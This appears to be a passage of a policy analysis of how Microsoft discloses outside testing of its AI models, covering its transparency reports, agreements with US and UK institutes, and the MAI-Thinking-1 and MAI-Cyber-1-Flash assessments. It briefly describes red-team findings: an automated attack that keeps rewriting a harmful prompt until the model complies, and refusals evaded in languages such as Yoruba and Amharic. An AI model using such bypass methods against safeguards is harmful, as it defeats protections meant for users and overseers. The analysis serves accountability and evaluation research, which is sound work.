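Two months after the first version of the framework, Microsoft filled in a questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. One question was whether the company uses independent outside expertise to identify and assess risks and, if so, how. That is close to the first part of Commitment VIII, so the answer was an obvious place for Microsoft to explain how outsiders take part.

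In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft repeats the framework's hedged sentence about external actors, then says that it looks for evaluators with expertise in a particular risk and engages them for tailored evaluations. Outside experts have also written prompts for test sets, helped the company define risks and advised on translation. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Microsoft mentions that outside evaluators need credentials to send requests through an API. The framework didn't mention API access until ten months later.

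These answers describe kinds of outsiders and one form of access, but no specific evaluator, model or result. Microsoft introduces the extra detail with the words "more broadly", so it may not apply to tracked capabilities. Much of the testing described in the questionnaire is about product harms, such as violent images or copyrighted song lyrics. The only completed outside check that Microsoft ties to named products is a certification of how it manages two versions of its Copilot assistant.

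Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company makes AI policies, which bears on who judges whether a policy is adequate. Microsoft consults a "multi-stakeholder group" whose listed members are its own researchers, engineers and lawyers, plus "other policy experts" whose employers the report doesn't name, though "multi-stakeholder" usually suggests outsiders.

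### Ten firms, eight specialists and 18 universities

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that over the previous year the company worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming. It also partnered with eight firms and government research institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This is the best public evidence that outsiders work on Microsoft's tracked capabilities.

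The passage leaves most of the five questions open. It doesn't name the firms, describe their access or report what they found. Microsoft writes that the firms help to assess its "AI technologies", a term that covers platforms and applications as well as models. A specialist in chemical weapons might have tested either a frontier model before release or the filters on a chatbot.

In the foreword, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer writes that the company launched the External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities across six continents. Microsoft is more cautious in the evaluation chapter, where it describes the alliance as a network it is still building, whose researchers, practitioners and regional specialists "can contribute" to red-teaming where it needs their expertise. Microsoft has not disclosed any assessment by the alliance so far. But the alliance does connect academics with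 the risks of Microsoft's AI, which the framework never does, so it would earn that cell a middle mark.

In the report's one sentence on adequacy, Microsoft writes that its 2026 revision of the framework reflects "feedback from internal and external stakeholders". It doesn't identify the stakeholders or describe what they wanted changed, so this too is only a general mention.

In the same passage, Microsoft claims that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, outsiders were probably already evaluating models as the new text describes, and the sparse 2025 wording understated what the company did. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the end of the six-monthly reassessments. Either ending them was a change in policy, or Microsoft's practice had already differed from what it publicly promised.

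Much of the other outside involvement in the report is useful but has nothing to do with frontier risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In the largest example, more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety of Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. Microsoft describes the clinicians' role more fully than the weapons specialists'. It also works with outside groups on tests across languages and on the psychological effects of chatbots, and it consults teenagers about AI companions.

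The same caution applies to the public consultation announced in September 2026 by Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's MAI models. Judging by the title of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), the consultation is about a code of conduct for those models. Setting rules for how a model should behave is different from assessing what it could do if someone misused it.

### Agreements with the US and UK governments

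In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

The parties describe the work differently. In Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the work includes jointly testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, the US agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI provide for evaluations before deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* emphasizes developing methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also includes research on how conversational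 AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts, which is closer to product safety.

These agreements show who takes part more clearly than anything else Microsoft has disclosed, and they cover the right risks. But they only provide for testing, and none of the three announcements identifies a model that either institute has examined. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft writes that outside evaluators "can help examine" how its models respond to misuse and to attempts to bypass safeguards, which describes what the agreements allow. The company's research with CAISI on attacks against AI agents and its partnerships with institutes in Australia and Singapore concern the science of evaluation.

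The agreements still count for a good deal toward a promise to explain, because Microsoft identifies the institutes, what they may assess and under which agreements. On the scale used for the framework, that narrowly earns "specified" for how governments take part in assessing the risks of models. Microsoft gets less credit because the explanation is in a different document, which readers of the framework may never open.

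### MAI-Thinking-1 as a worked example

Microsoft's best-documented general-purpose model is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that it introduced in June 2026. Microsoft had opened the model to public preview by 12 August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). The red-teaming chapter of the technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes internal and independent work separately.

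Microsoft AI recruited external annotators for its internal programme, screened them for skill at writing hostile prompts and gave them access to internal versions of the model. Together with the company's safety researchers, they ran more than 2,170 scenarios. But the annotators worked from a list of scenarios that Microsoft AI had prepared, each aimed at a particular policy, so they had little scope to design their own tests.

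The independent work is harder to interpret. Microsoft AI attributes it to "Microsoft's AI Red Team (AIRT) and third-party vendors", which groups the company's own staff with outside contractors. The testers found two main weaknesses. The model was vulnerable to an automated attack in which software keeps rewriting a harmful prompt, dropping the versions that fail, until the model complies. It also gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI retrained the model in response to both, but readers can't tell whether the vendors or Microsoft's own team found either problem.

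The most important disclosure for Commitment VIII is that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". The red-teamers therefore studied whether people could get past the model's refusals, including on cyber misuse, but did not measure how much the model could help an attacker who succeeded. Microsoft AI does report how the model handles questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but those scores measure how well it balances refusing with helping, not its ability.

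The omission may be consistent with the framework, because training the model probably took far less computing than the screening threshold of 10^26 operations. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 35 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 33.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, before reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10^24 operations, or a fourteenth of the threshold. Below the threshold, the model would need screening only if a team was optimising it for frontier performance, and a deeper assessment only if the screening found frontier abilities. Microsoft AI doesn't disclose in the red-teaming chapter whether it screened the model, and neither that chapter nor the model card gives a risk classification.

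California's SB 53 uses the same threshold but also counts computing used in later training. By the same estimate, the act would not require Microsoft to summarize outside evaluators' role in assessing MAI-Thinking-1 unless reinforcement learning took many times more computing than pre-training.

Microsoft may have done more before the August preview. In its transparency report, it mentions "broader testing" after the private preview but does not say who did it. In its catalogue entry for the preview, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft warns that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls.

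### A cybersecurity model with an outside assessment

Microsoft comes closer to a full answer for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a smaller, specialised model released in July 2026 that finds and repairs flaws in software. A model that can find flaws may also help attackers, and offensive cyberoperations are a tracked capability. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a four-part assessment that ended with an outside party's own examination of the model.

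| Question | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Unnamed vendors, alongside Microsoft's own red team | One unnamed "independent third party" |
| Which model did they examine? | MAI-Thinking-1, version not given | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, after training |
| Did they test a tracked capability? | Cyber misuse, but no structured capability tests | Probably, since the wider assessment covered cyber capabilities |
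| What access did they have? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Did anyone publish the results? | Two weaknesses, with no indication of who found them | One sentence reporting no critical-severity findings |

That one sentence gives little information. "Critical-severity" may describe how serious a particular flaw is, so it need not match the framework's critical rating. The assessor could also have found less severe problems that Microsoft AI didn't list. The model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks, so a reassuring result is less surprising than it would be for a stronger model. Because the Seoul commitments define frontier models as general-purpose ones, a specialised model arguably falls outside Commitment VIII.

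The card will also date quickly. On 17 November 2026 the company announced a successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, and an assessment of the July model is not evidence about the new model's safety. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that the new model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark.

### Models that Microsoft deploys but did not build

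The framework covers models that Microsoft develops, which for years were not the most capable ones it offered. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft relied on advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and is still working on its own general-purpose frontier model. Those companies arrange the outside testing of their models before release. If OpenAI hires a laboratory to test a model that later powers Copilot, that is evidence of OpenAI's practice rather than Microsoft's.

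Microsoft disclosed in its 2025 transparency report that its pre-deployment reviews in 2024 covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft is an outsider with respect to OpenAI's models, but its reviewers are internal, so their reviews don't count as outside assessment of Microsoft's own products.

The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2023. Its current status is unconfirmed, and Microsoft doesn't mention it when describing release reviews in the 2026 report, so it is best treated as part of the partnership's history. Even an active board would be weak evidence of outside scrutiny, because both companies would have a commercial interest in the release.

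Commitment VIII may cover more than the framework does. It applies to each company's "AI models and systems", and a Copilot product that runs on OpenAI's model is arguably a Microsoft system. Microsoft could state in one sentence whether, for such products, it relies on the developer's outside testing or commissions its own.

### Undisclosed testing and absent testing

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* names no outside evaluator and leaves several fields blank, with a note that "the provider has not supplied this information". It refers readers to the technical report for safety, and that report mentions the vendors. Someone who read only the card might wrongly conclude that no outsider had tested the model.

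Microsoft has disclosed that the eight specialist organisations worked on severe risks, but not which models they examined. They may have tested MAI-Thinking-1 separately from the work in the technical report, or they may never have seen it. Both possibilities are consistent with what the company has published.

Microsoft doesn't explain why it withholds the missing details in its main passages on outside evaluators in the Hiroshima answers, the 2026 transparency report or the documents on the two MAI models. It does say that it restricts access to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash because attackers could misuse the model. That risk would also justify keeping the test materials private, but not concealing whether the evaluator could switch off the safety filters or was free to publish its findings.
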